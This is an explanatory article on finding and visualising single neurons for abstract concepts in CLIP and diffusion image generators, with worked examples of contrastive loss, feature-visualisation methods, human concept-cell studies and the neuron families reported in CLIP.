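# Finding and activating single neurons for abstract concepts in CLIP and diffusion models

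## CLIP, Stable Diffusion and what counts as a neuron in them

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a neural network that measures how well an image and a piece of text match. Stable Diffusion is a family of models that generate images from text. Both contain many thousands of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron turns its input into a number, its activation, and researchers say that the neuron fires when this number is high. It is hard to say what makes many neurons fire, but for some it is surprisingly easy. A few neurons in CLIP, for example, fire for a photograph of a particular person, a cartoon of that person and a picture of the person's name in print. Others seem to do the same for abstract concepts, such as an emotion, a region of the world, a season or an art style. These concepts have no fixed appearance, so no single shape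 or colour could explain the response.

### How CLIP learns to match images and text

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. To cover as many subjects as possible, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, which included every common word in the English Wikipedia and the titles of its more popular articles. The data therefore included many names and places as well as everyday objects.

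The match between an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$ is their cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{\langle u,v\rangle}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

Training runs on batches of $N$ pairs. The network compares every image in the batch with every text, which gives $N$ correct pairings and $N^2-N$ wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, but three invented pairs are enough to show the arithmetic:

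| | "a dog in the snow" | "sunset over Lisbon" | "feeling lonely tonight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | **0.30** | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Photo of a city at dusk | 0.12 | **0.28** | 0.14 |
| Photo of a man at a dark window | 0.16 | 0.11 | **0.25** |

The contrastive loss treats each row as a multiple-choice question: which of these captions belongs to this image? With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, the loss over the rows is

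$$L_{\text{image}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how much small differences in similarity matter. It starts at 0.07, and training adjusts it. In the first row, dividing the similarities by 0.07 and taking exponentials gives about 72.7, 8.5 and 4.2. The right caption therefore gets 85% of the total, and the loss for the dog photo is −log 0.85, or about 0.16. The average loss over the three rows is 0.24. The same calculation down the columns, which matches each caption to an image, gives an average of 0.23. The full loss is the mean of the two averages, about 0.235. A network that gave all nine cells the same similarity would have a loss of log 3, about 1.10.

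Only differences matter in this formula. A wrong pairing can keep a positive similarity as long as the right one is clearly higher.

The third pair is the interesting one for abstract concepts, because loneliness isn't an object in the photograph. The image encoder can raise that 0.25 only by picking up cues that tend to go with the mood. Those cues can include writing in the picture. Radford and colleagues noticed early on that CLIP was beginning to recognize text in images. They rendered sentences as images and trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The classifier was right 80.5% of the time, about as often as an older method that worked from the text itself.

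CLIP can sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognize. The user writes a sentence like "a photo of a dog" for each category, and CLIP assigns the image to the category whose sentence is most similar to it.

### How Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into an image

Stable Diffusion uses a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to reduce the computation needed for image generation. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training a strong one could take hundreds of days of GPU time. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers and can restore it with little visible loss. For example, a compression factor of 8 turns 512 × 512 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid. The diffusion model then works in this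 compressed, or latent, space.

The second part is the denoiser. During training, a program takes a compressed image, adds a random amount of noise to it, and has the denoiser predict the noise:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(y))\|^2\,\right]$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy grid at step $t$, $y$ the prompt and $\tau_\theta(y)$ the output of the text encoder (a different $\tau$ from CLIP's temperature). To make an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. The autoencoder then expands the result into pixels. In the original Stable Diffusion, the denoiser is a UNet, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it.

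The prompt gets in through cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Each position in the image grid supplies a query $Q$, and each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$. A position whose query matches the key for "red" takes in more of that token's value. This happens in several UNet layers at every denoising step.

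The text encoder has changed a good deal between versions. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) lists the encoders of the early models, which all come from CLIP or from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) traces the later move towards T5, a text model from Google, and then to large language models. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) names the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image, and *Lens* (2026) presents an image generator built on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight language model.

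| Image generator | Text encoder | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | UNet |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | UNet |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | UNet |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 Medium | two CLIP-type encoders and T5-XXL | diffusion transformer |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | T5-XXL, plus one summary vector from CLIP ViT-L | diffusion transformer |
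| FLUX.2 Klein | Qwen3 | diffusion transformer |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | diffusion transformer |
| Lens | GPT-OSS | diffusion transformer |

The denoiser has changed too. According to *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026), a typical text-to-image model now pairs a pretrained language model with a diffusion transformer, which uses attention layers where the UNet mainly used convolutions. The network is also trained to predict the difference between the noise and the clean image instead of the noise alone.

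A neuron found in CLIP is usually not at work in Stable Diffusion, because Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder, and the neurons that fire for photographs, drawings and printed words are in the image encoder. There is also some evidence that the text encoder contributes less than people thought. Spingarn and colleagues replaced each word's vector with an average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position, which removes the influence of the rest of the prompt on that vector. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein still produced images that an automated judge rated about as highly as the normal ones. If that is right, the denoisers in these models combine the words of a prompt themselves, so the denoiser is a sensible place to look for neurons that stand for whole concepts.

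### What a neuron is in each network

A neuron is one unit of a network and outputs a single number. What counts as a unit depends on the architecture. Radford and colleagues built five versions of CLIP's image encoder as ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and three as vision transformers.

Much of the work on concept neurons uses a mid-sized ResNet called RN50x4. In that work, a neuron is a channel in the last convolutional layer, which has 2,560 of them. Each channel applies one learned filter at every position, so it gives a 9 × 9 grid of numbers for a single image. Researchers have to reduce this grid to one number, for example by taking its average or maximum. A final attention step then combines all the channels into CLIP's output vector, whose 640 numbers are not neurons in the sense used here.

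A vision transformer splits the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It adds one "class" token, which is used to produce the output. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, define a neuron as one hidden unit of an MLP block. The neuron computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of the token's vector and applying a fixed function called GELU, which leaves large positive values nearly unchanged and moves negative ones towards zero. It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by the activation, to the token. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, and every neuron has a separate activation for each of the 50 tokens.

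In Stable Diffusion's denoiser, a neuron is likewise a channel of a convolutional layer or a hidden unit in an MLP block. The denoiser runs many times for one image, so a neuron's activation varies across steps as well as positions. A claim that a neuron "fires for winter" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the steps at which it fires.

Some diffusion papers use "neuron" differently. *Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports "concept neurons" in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but these are individual parameters in the matrices that produce the keys and values for attention. A parameter, or weight, is a fixed number after training and has no activation. The two usages also lead to very different counts, since a matrix that turns 768 numbers into 320 has 320 outputs, or neurons in the ordinary sense, but 245,760 weights. "A small cluster of neurons" in the weight sense can therefore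 affect many ordinary neurons.

### Multimodal, multi-faceted and polysemantic

A multimodal neuron responds to the same concept in photographs, drawings and images of written words. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one in CLIP that fires for Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the printed word "spider".

A neuron is multi-faceted if it responds to more than one distinct kind of input, and each kind is called a facet. For example, a neuron for grocery stores might fire both for shopfronts and for the aisles inside, which look very different. Multimodal neurons are a special case in which written words are one facet and pictures are another.

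A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. Gandelsman and colleagues give the example of a CLIP neuron that is associated with both ships and cars. The label is partly a matter of judgement, because a person who thinks of ships and cars as "vehicles" would call the same neuron multi-faceted.

According to the superposition hypothesis, the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. Researchers still disagree about whether this makes single neurons the wrong thing to study.

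### The recordings from epilepsy patients

The idea of a multimodal neuron comes from neuroscience. Nick Cammarata, one of Goh's co-authors, noticed that the CLIP neurons resembled cells that Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues had found in people and described in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005).

The recordings came from eight patients with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had put electrodes into the patients' brains to find where the seizures began, and fine wires at the tips picked up the firing of nearby cells. The wires were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In a morning session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The team later showed three to eight different views of each person, building, animal or object whose picture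 had set off a response. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each. A response counted only if it rose more than five standard deviations above the cell's resting level and included at least two spikes.

Over 21 sessions the team recorded 993 units. A unit is either one cell or a few neighbouring cells whose signals the wires could not separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. Of those 132, 51 were invariant, meaning they responded more consistently to different views of the same person or thing than to random sets of pictures. Eight of the 132 also responded to a person's written name and to no other name. These eight units are the most like CLIP's multimodal neurons, and they made up less than 1% of all the units recorded, although the team tested names in only 18 of the sessions.

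The best-known of them was a single cell in one patient's right hippocampus. It fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the letters of her name. It also fired for pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for other pictures of Catwoman. Another unit fired for both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the unit seems to have responded to what the patient believed the picture showed.

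Many people call these "grandmother cells", after an old thought experiment about a cell that fires only for your grandmother. *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* compares this idea with what Quian Quiroga calls concept cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the grandmother-cell reading in the original article. Some of their units responded to two different people, and the patients saw only a tiny sample of everything they could have recognised. If each cell responded to just one subject, finding that subject in half an hour would also have been very unlikely.

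A year later Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues quantified the last point in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, using 1,425 units from 11 patients. They estimated that a typical unit responds to about 0.54% of stimuli. If an adult can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, each cell would fire for some 50 to 150 of them, and a typical picture would activate about five million cells. The grandmother reading fits these data poorly. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures, so if every cell had a single subject out of 10,000, there would be about 0.4 responses per session. On average, 7.9 units responded. The sample did lean towards celebrities and relatives, who probably trigger more responses than most things would, but that seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap. Waydo and colleagues treat 0.54% as an upper limit, partly because electrodes miss cells that stay silent.

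Later recordings are consistent with this. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, showed each stimulus 30 times and added spoken names. Seven of their 35 responsive units fired for more than one person. Even when a unit responded to both a person's face and name, the timing of its response differed in 44% of comparisons between a picture and a written name, but in only 8% between two pictures of the same person.

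Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, recorded 3,581 neurons from 19 patients and found cells that respond to groups of faces with similar visual features. Some cells that seem to encode a person may therefore encode a type of face instead. Facial features can't fully explain the Halle Berry cell, though, because it also responds to her printed name.

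## Optimising an image to make one neuron fire

A program can build an image from scratch that makes an artificial neuron fire strongly, whereas Quian Quiroga and colleagues could test a patient's brain cells only with pictures they had chosen beforehand. Researchers call the procedure activation maximisation and the finished image a feature visualisation. When OpenAI described CLIP's concept neurons in 2021, it relied on feature visualisations and dataset examples, which are the existing images that make a neuron fire most.

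### Following the gradient

A network is differentiable, which means that a program can calculate how much a neuron's activation would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. Doing this for every pixel gives the gradient, $\nabla a(x)$, where $x$ is the image and $a(x)$ the activation. Activation maximisation then goes as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and compute the neuron's activation.
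3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels.
4. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation: $x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla a(x)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps.

Training a network uses much the same calculation, except that training changes the weights and here only the image changes.

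For a convolutional channel, $a(x)$ can cover the whole grid of activations or just one position. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) mostly optimised the whole channel.

Dataset examples are easier to get, but they don't separate what activates a neuron from what happens to appear alongside it. If most photographs of dogs' faces also contain grass, most of the top images for a dog-face neuron will too, and it's hard to tell whether the grass helps activate the neuron. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation can separate the two, since grass that doesn't raise the activation shouldn't appear.

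### Why the bare method gives noise

The five steps above usually raise the activation a lot, but the image looks like coloured static with faint hints of a pattern.

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that these run from 0 to 1 and that the activation changes by 0.01 for each unit of change in any of them. Moving every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation, which a person would hardly notice, adds 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Moving a thousand of them all the way from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, adds only 10. A faint pattern over the whole image can therefore raise the activation more than a bold shape in one part of it. Real networks aren't this simple, but the same thing happens in adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify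 them. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses one framework both to visualise neurons and to create adversarial examples.

In convolutional networks, a fine checkerboard also builds up in the image, because many layers move a filter across it two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the pixels between them under only one, so the gradient is stronger on alternate pixels. Olah and colleagues think this is an important cause of the noise, but say they don't fully understand where it comes from.

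### Penalties, random shifts and frequencies

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for looking unnatural:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\; a(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

Here $R(x)$ is the penalty, or regulariser, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose an image of static reaches an activation of 12 with a total variation of 40, while a clear drawing reaches 9 with a total variation of 10. The static scores higher at $\lambda=0.05$, by 10 to 8.5, but the drawing scores higher at $\lambda=0.2$, by 7 to 4. However, total variation also penalises the sharp edges of real objects.

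Random transformations avoid some of this. Before each step, the program shifts, scales and rotates the image slightly, so that it ends up maximising the average activation over many versions:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. A shift of one pixel swaps the light and dark squares of a checkerboard, so a checkerboard that raised the activation before the shift may lower it afterwards. A dog's eye is still a dog's eye one pixel to the left. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

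They also changed what the program adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the picture once to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Instead of storing pixels, the program stores a number $z$ for each wave and converts the waves to pixels when it runs the network:

$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(b\odot z)$$

$\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $b$ is a fixed list that gives finer waves smaller weights, as in natural images. If the weight is one over the frequency, a wave ten times finer grows a hundred times more slowly under plain gradient ascent, because the weight applies once when the gradient passes from the pixels back to $z$ and again when the new $z$ becomes pixels. Olah and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which evens out step sizes, so the difference there is closer to tenfold. They treated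 colour similarly, by separating the red, green and blue values that usually rise and fall together.

This scheme makes broad shapes form before fine detail, without changing which images are possible or which one is best. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to a different kind of image. The activation kept improving as they added steps, which suggests that the search had not finished, but the scheme also seemed to reduce noise when they turned off everything else.

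A stronger constraint is to search only among images that an image generator can produce. The results look much more realistic, but it is hard to tell which details come from the generator and which from the neuron.

### Why one picture isn't enough

Gradient ascent finds one image, but no single image represents a neuron with many facets. Suppose the grocery-store neuron takes input from earlier units that detect shopfronts and aisles. If its activation is the larger of the two signals, the search will strengthen whichever is larger at the start, and the other feature will never appear in the image. If its activation is the sum, the best image will have a shopfront and an aisle jumbled together. Goh and colleagues describe both failures. Multimodal neurons are especially hard because a face and a printed name look almost nothing alike.

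*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes a way to make a separate picture for each facet of a neuron. They gathered the images that activated the neuron most, sorted them into clusters and started one optimisation from each cluster. This gave ten pictures for the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier. They found no noticeable facets in the first two layers of the network, but from the third layer on the facets became increasingly diverse. One picture for a neuron in the sixth layer seems to combine a turtle with a scuba diver.

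Olah and colleagues optimised several images together, without clustering, and added a term that rewards differences between them. For each image, they computed how strongly every pair of channels in a layer fires at the same positions, which captures something like the image's style, and then penalised images whose results were similar. One neuron seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads when they optimised a single image, but several images, some without eyes, showed that it responded mostly to fur. The dataset examples for this neuron included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. But the method can add irrelevant things, such as eyes, just to make the images different, and it doesn't neatly separate, say, footballs from golf balls.

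### Steering the picture towards a facet

Gabriel Goh developed this diversity technique into faceted feature visualisation, in which the researcher chooses the facet. The method splits the network in two. The lower part, $g$, turns the image into a list of intermediate activations, and the upper part, $f$, turns that list into the activation of the neuron under study, so $a(x)=f(g(x))$.

To get a face, for example, the researcher first collects pictures of faces and a set of ordinary photographs. The next step is to train a linear probe on $g$. This is a simple classifier that gives each intermediate activation a weight, so that the weighted sum is high for faces and low for other pictures. Call the list of weights $w$. The program then maximises

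$$f(g(x))+w^{T}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The first term is the usual one and makes the neuron fire. The second makes the image look like a face, but it multiplies each intermediate activation by $\nabla f$, the effect of that activation on the neuron. It would be simpler to add $w^Tg(x)$ and leave out the gradient. An example with three intermediate units shows why that is worse:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
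|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, $g$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Effect on the neuron, $\nabla f$ | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | |
| Weight in the face probe, $w$ | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | |
| Plain term, $w\odot g$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | **6** |
| Gated term, $w\odot g\odot\nabla f$ | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | **−0.5** |

The plain term gives this image a score of 6, and most of it comes from units 2 and 3. But unit 2 has no effect on the neuron, and unit 3 inhibits it. A program that maximised the plain term would keep adding the face features that those two units detect, and would draw a face whether or not the neuron responds to that sort of face. In the gated term, unit 2 drops out and unit 3 counts against the image. Of the three, only unit 1 is still worth raising. (The gradient changes along with the image, so the program has to recompute it at every step.)

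Goh and colleagues found that the gated version gives far better pictures, and they believe this filtering is the reason. They trained probes for faces, text, logos, poses, architecture, indoor scenes and nature, using existing photo collections for several. Optimising an image for the same neuron can then give a portrait with the face probe and lettering with the text probe.

These pictures need careful interpretation because a person picked the theme. A portrait from the face probe shows what kind of face excites the neuron, but not whether the neuron responds to faces more than to other things, or even whether it responds to them often. Dataset examples are better for answering those two questions.

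Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size they examined, but they had trouble getting feature visualisation to work on the largest models and didn't know why.

### Holding the magnitudes fixed

Larger networks outside CLIP were also harder to visualise. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the frequency method of Olah and colleagues to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes, and measured how strong each wave was in them. Fine waves were much stronger than in real photographs. They saw no such excess in older networks such as VGG, so suppressing fine waves seems to prevent the excess in a shallow network but not in a deep one.

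Their method, MACO, takes the choice away. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets all the magnitudes to their average over ImageNet, $r$, and optimises only the phases, $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

This works because people recognise objects mainly from the phases. There is no penalty left to tune, and there are half as many values to optimise. The only random transformations MACO needs are added noise and crops that average a quarter of the image's size. It also averages the pixel gradients from every step into a map of which areas mattered, so the rest of the picture can be faded out.

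Fel and colleagues tested whether other classifiers recognised the intended class in 500 pictures from each of three networks. For pictures made from FlexiViT, a vision transformer, a ConvNeXt network recognised 96% of MACO's and 52% of those from the frequency method. An EfficientNet recognised 88% and 25%. The gain was smaller on FID, a measure of how far a set of images is from real photographs, which fell from 250 to 231 (lower is better). People also predicted a network's responses better after seeing MACO's pictures. But all of these scores are for output classes, which have a known right answer, unlike hidden neurons.

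In an ablation, Fel and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time. Without the crops and the noise, the activation rose from about 5 to almost 12, but the images moved further from real photographs. The most natural image is evidently not the one that activates the neuron most strongly. Fel and colleagues also point out that restricting images to natural magnitudes could hide anything unnatural that the network relies on.

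MACO can also visualise hidden channels in a vision transformer. A year earlier, in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) had developed another way to visualise transformers. They found that neurons in CLIP's transformer respond more to concepts, such as death and music, than to visual features.

### Inverting CLIP as a whole

A related approach puts CLIP's entire output in place of the neuron. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, searched for the image that best matches a prompt $p$:

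$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\cos\big(V(\tau(x)),\,T(p)\big)-\alpha\,\text{TV}(x)-\beta\|x\|_1$$

$V$ is CLIP's image encoder and $T$ its text encoder. The two penalties are total variation and the sum of the absolute pixel values. The program starts at 64 × 64 pixels to settle the layout first, then moves up to 128 after 900 steps and to 224 after 1,800. At each step it optimises a batch of versions of the image with different random rotations, shifts, colours and noise.

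This makes it possible to request an image of any abstract concept that has a name. The image for "an interested person" had enlarged ears, as if the person were listening closely, and the image for someone jumping in a park had motion blur. Word order had much less effect, and "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog.

The images also contain things the prompt didn't mention. Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images for "A successful student in university", and a second CLIP model classified 98 of them as men. It classified all 100 images of a nurse as women. The second model could also be biased, although its classifications matched nearly every time when the prompt specified a gender. Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged images made for "A beautiful landscape" as sexual. The words closest to that prompt in CLIP's vector space were harmless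 ones like "scenic" and "mountains", but the words closest to the finished image were mostly obscene. An image can therefore closely match both its prompt and unrelated words. Kazemi and colleagues take this as a sign of what was in CLIP's training data, but they caution that CLIP may not behave this way in normal use.

A drawback of inversion for studying single neurons is that the whole image encoder contributes to the picture, so a researcher can't tell from the picture which neuron was responsible for the ears.

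Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, kept the cosine but dropped the penalties. They wrote the image as a sum of components at many resolutions:

$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

$P_r$ is an image of $r\times r$ pixels, with $r$ running from 1 to 224, and tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The program optimises all the components together. A colour value in the 1 × 1 component affects all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient sums contributions from all of them. Contributions that agree across the image add up, while those that alternate in sign, as in a checkerboard pattern, cancel out. Broad structure therefore forms earlier, much as it does in the frequency method.

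The program runs 100 steps in seconds on one GPU. It uses 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image at a time and averages over three CLIP models. In the finished image, the power of the waves falls with the square of their frequency, as it does in photographs, without any term for this in the objective, whereas MACO has to impose its magnitudes. Fort and Whitaker also compared versions of the method by eye. Optimising the pixels directly gave adversarial noise, using shifts and several models gave some structure, and only the version with all the resolutions gave a coherent picture.

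One of their tricks was to steer the program away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because otherwise the images that CLIP scored as the best match for a description often had the words written in them. One would expect this if the same multimodal neurons respond to a thing and to its printed name.

It is still difficult to get clear pictures from some CLIP models. Fort and Whitaker found that a few were particularly bad, for no obvious reason. *Readout Representation* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the weights of an untrained convolutional network, whose output is the image. It reports that this was unstable with CLIP ViT-L/14 and often gave an image of one uniform colour, although it shows only a single sample. Four years after Goh and colleagues reported trouble with the largest models, there still doesn't seem to be a good explanation of why some CLIP models give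 clear pictures and others don't.

### Typical images instead of extreme ones

Whatever their target, the methods so far all maximise a score. The result can be a super-stimulus, an image that activates a unit more strongly than anything in the real world does. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts human brain activity. An optimised image activated the model's face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did.

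Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why this is a problem in principle. Maximising $a(x)-\lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the peak of the probability distribution

$$\pi(x)\propto e^{a(x)-\lambda R(x)}$$

The regulariser is therefore an assumption about which images are likely, and the optimised picture reflects that assumption as well as the neuron. With total variation, part of any smoothness comes from the penalty. The image at the peak may also look nothing like a typical image. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in an image is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on grey. The most likely image is plain grey, but in practice every image drawn this way is static, about 388 standard deviations (the square root of 150,528) from the grey one.

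Zhou and colleagues therefore use a diffusion model to sample from a distribution of natural images, weighted towards strong activations. For 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision model, human raters gave the resulting images an average clarity score of 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.92 for MACO's images. However, these features were learned by a kind of sparse autoencoder and were not single neurons.

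*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) still optimises pixels, but to match reference images rather than to maximise the neuron's activation. For a hidden neuron, the references are the patches of training photographs that activate it most. The method optimises a new image until its activations in earlier layers have the same spread of values as those of the references.

The comparison works by rank. Suppose a channel has the values (5, 1, 3) at three positions in the new image and (2, 9, 4) in a reference. The highest value in the new image should become 9, the middle one 4 and the lowest 2, so the target is (9, 2, 4). The loss is the mean squared difference, (16 + 1 + 1)/3, or 6. Only the set of values matters, so the dog's nose doesn't have to be in the same place as in the photograph. But a picture tiled with noses has far too many high values in that channel, so its loss is large.

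Reference images for a dog-face neuron often contain grass, so matching them would bring grass back into the optimised image. Görgün and colleagues find that ordinary activation maximisation can also include such irrelevant details, though researchers in 2017 hoped it would not. To reduce them, they multiply each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron, much as the faceted method does with the gradient.

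To test the results, they had a CLIP model name the class in each picture. These are the percentages it got right, with "frequency method" standing for that of Olah and colleagues:

| Network | Real photographs | VITAL | MACO | Frequency method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 66.6 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 63.5 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 17.5 | 10.3 |

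The gap is very large, and people also found VITAL's pictures easier to understand. But VITAL had photographs of the right class to imitate, while MACO had only the average magnitudes. The scores also depend a lot on the set-up. Görgün and colleagues found that a ResNet50 recognised 29% of the MACO pictures made from it. Fel and colleagues found that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO pictures made from a similar network.

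VITAL also loses some of optimisation's appeal, because its pictures can only recombine what the references contain. If a neuron responds to something missing from the dataset, VITAL is unlikely to find it. Nobody yet knows how well it would work on multimodal neurons, because Görgün and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet and left CLIP's vision transformers for future work.

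## Multimodal neurons found in CLIP and related models

In 2021, Goh and colleagues surveyed the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, concentrating on RN50x4. Gabriel Goh and a co-author, Michael Petrov, had first noticed the Spider-Man neuron while looking through dataset examples. The team studied neurons using feature visualisations, dataset examples, and the English words that activated each neuron most when rendered as images.

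To estimate how many neurons have a clear meaning, the team checked a sample of 50. They judged 38 of them (76%) interpretable and 9 (18%) polysemantic but with facets that made sense. They couldn't interpret the other 3 (6%). The 95% interval for the first figure is

$$0.76\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times0.24}{50}}$$

or 64% to 88%. This only allows for the luck of which 50 neurons ended up in the sample. The judges were the researchers themselves, and people can often find a theme in a page of pictures if they expect one. Stricter judges might well give a figure below 64%.

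### People, emotions, regions and other families

The team sorted the neurons into families by hand, and named each one after looking at hundreds of images and words that activated it. These are some of the families:

| Family | What activates the neurons |
|---|---|
| People | A public figure's face, name and symbols. A Jesus neuron fires for crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name. |
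| Emotions | Facial expressions, body language and words. A happiness neuron fires for smiles and for the word "joy". |
| Regions | Place names, maps, buildings, clothing, wildlife and local scripts |
| Religions | Symbols, icons, buildings and texts |
| Art styles | Particular ways of drawing, rendering or photographing something |
| Time | Cues to a season, day, month, year or historical era |
| Counting | Repeated copies of a person or thing, depending on how many there are |
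| Colours | Objects of one colour and related words. A yellow neuron fires for the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". |
| Typography | Letter patterns such as "-ing", whatever the word means |

Most of these neurons also fire, less strongly, for things associated with their main subject. A Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron fires for pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore compare the neurons to topics, like the themes a language model learns from words that occur together. They are wary of the neuroscientists' term "concept neuron" because it might encourage people to read too much into the neurons.

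The layer has dozens of emotion neurons, which fire for animals and drawings as well as people. A surprise neuron fires even when most of the face is hidden, and also for the text "OMG!". A neuron for creativity fires for pictures of art studios. These neurons respond to cues such as a smile or a word in the picture, so they don't show that CLIP can tell what someone feels.

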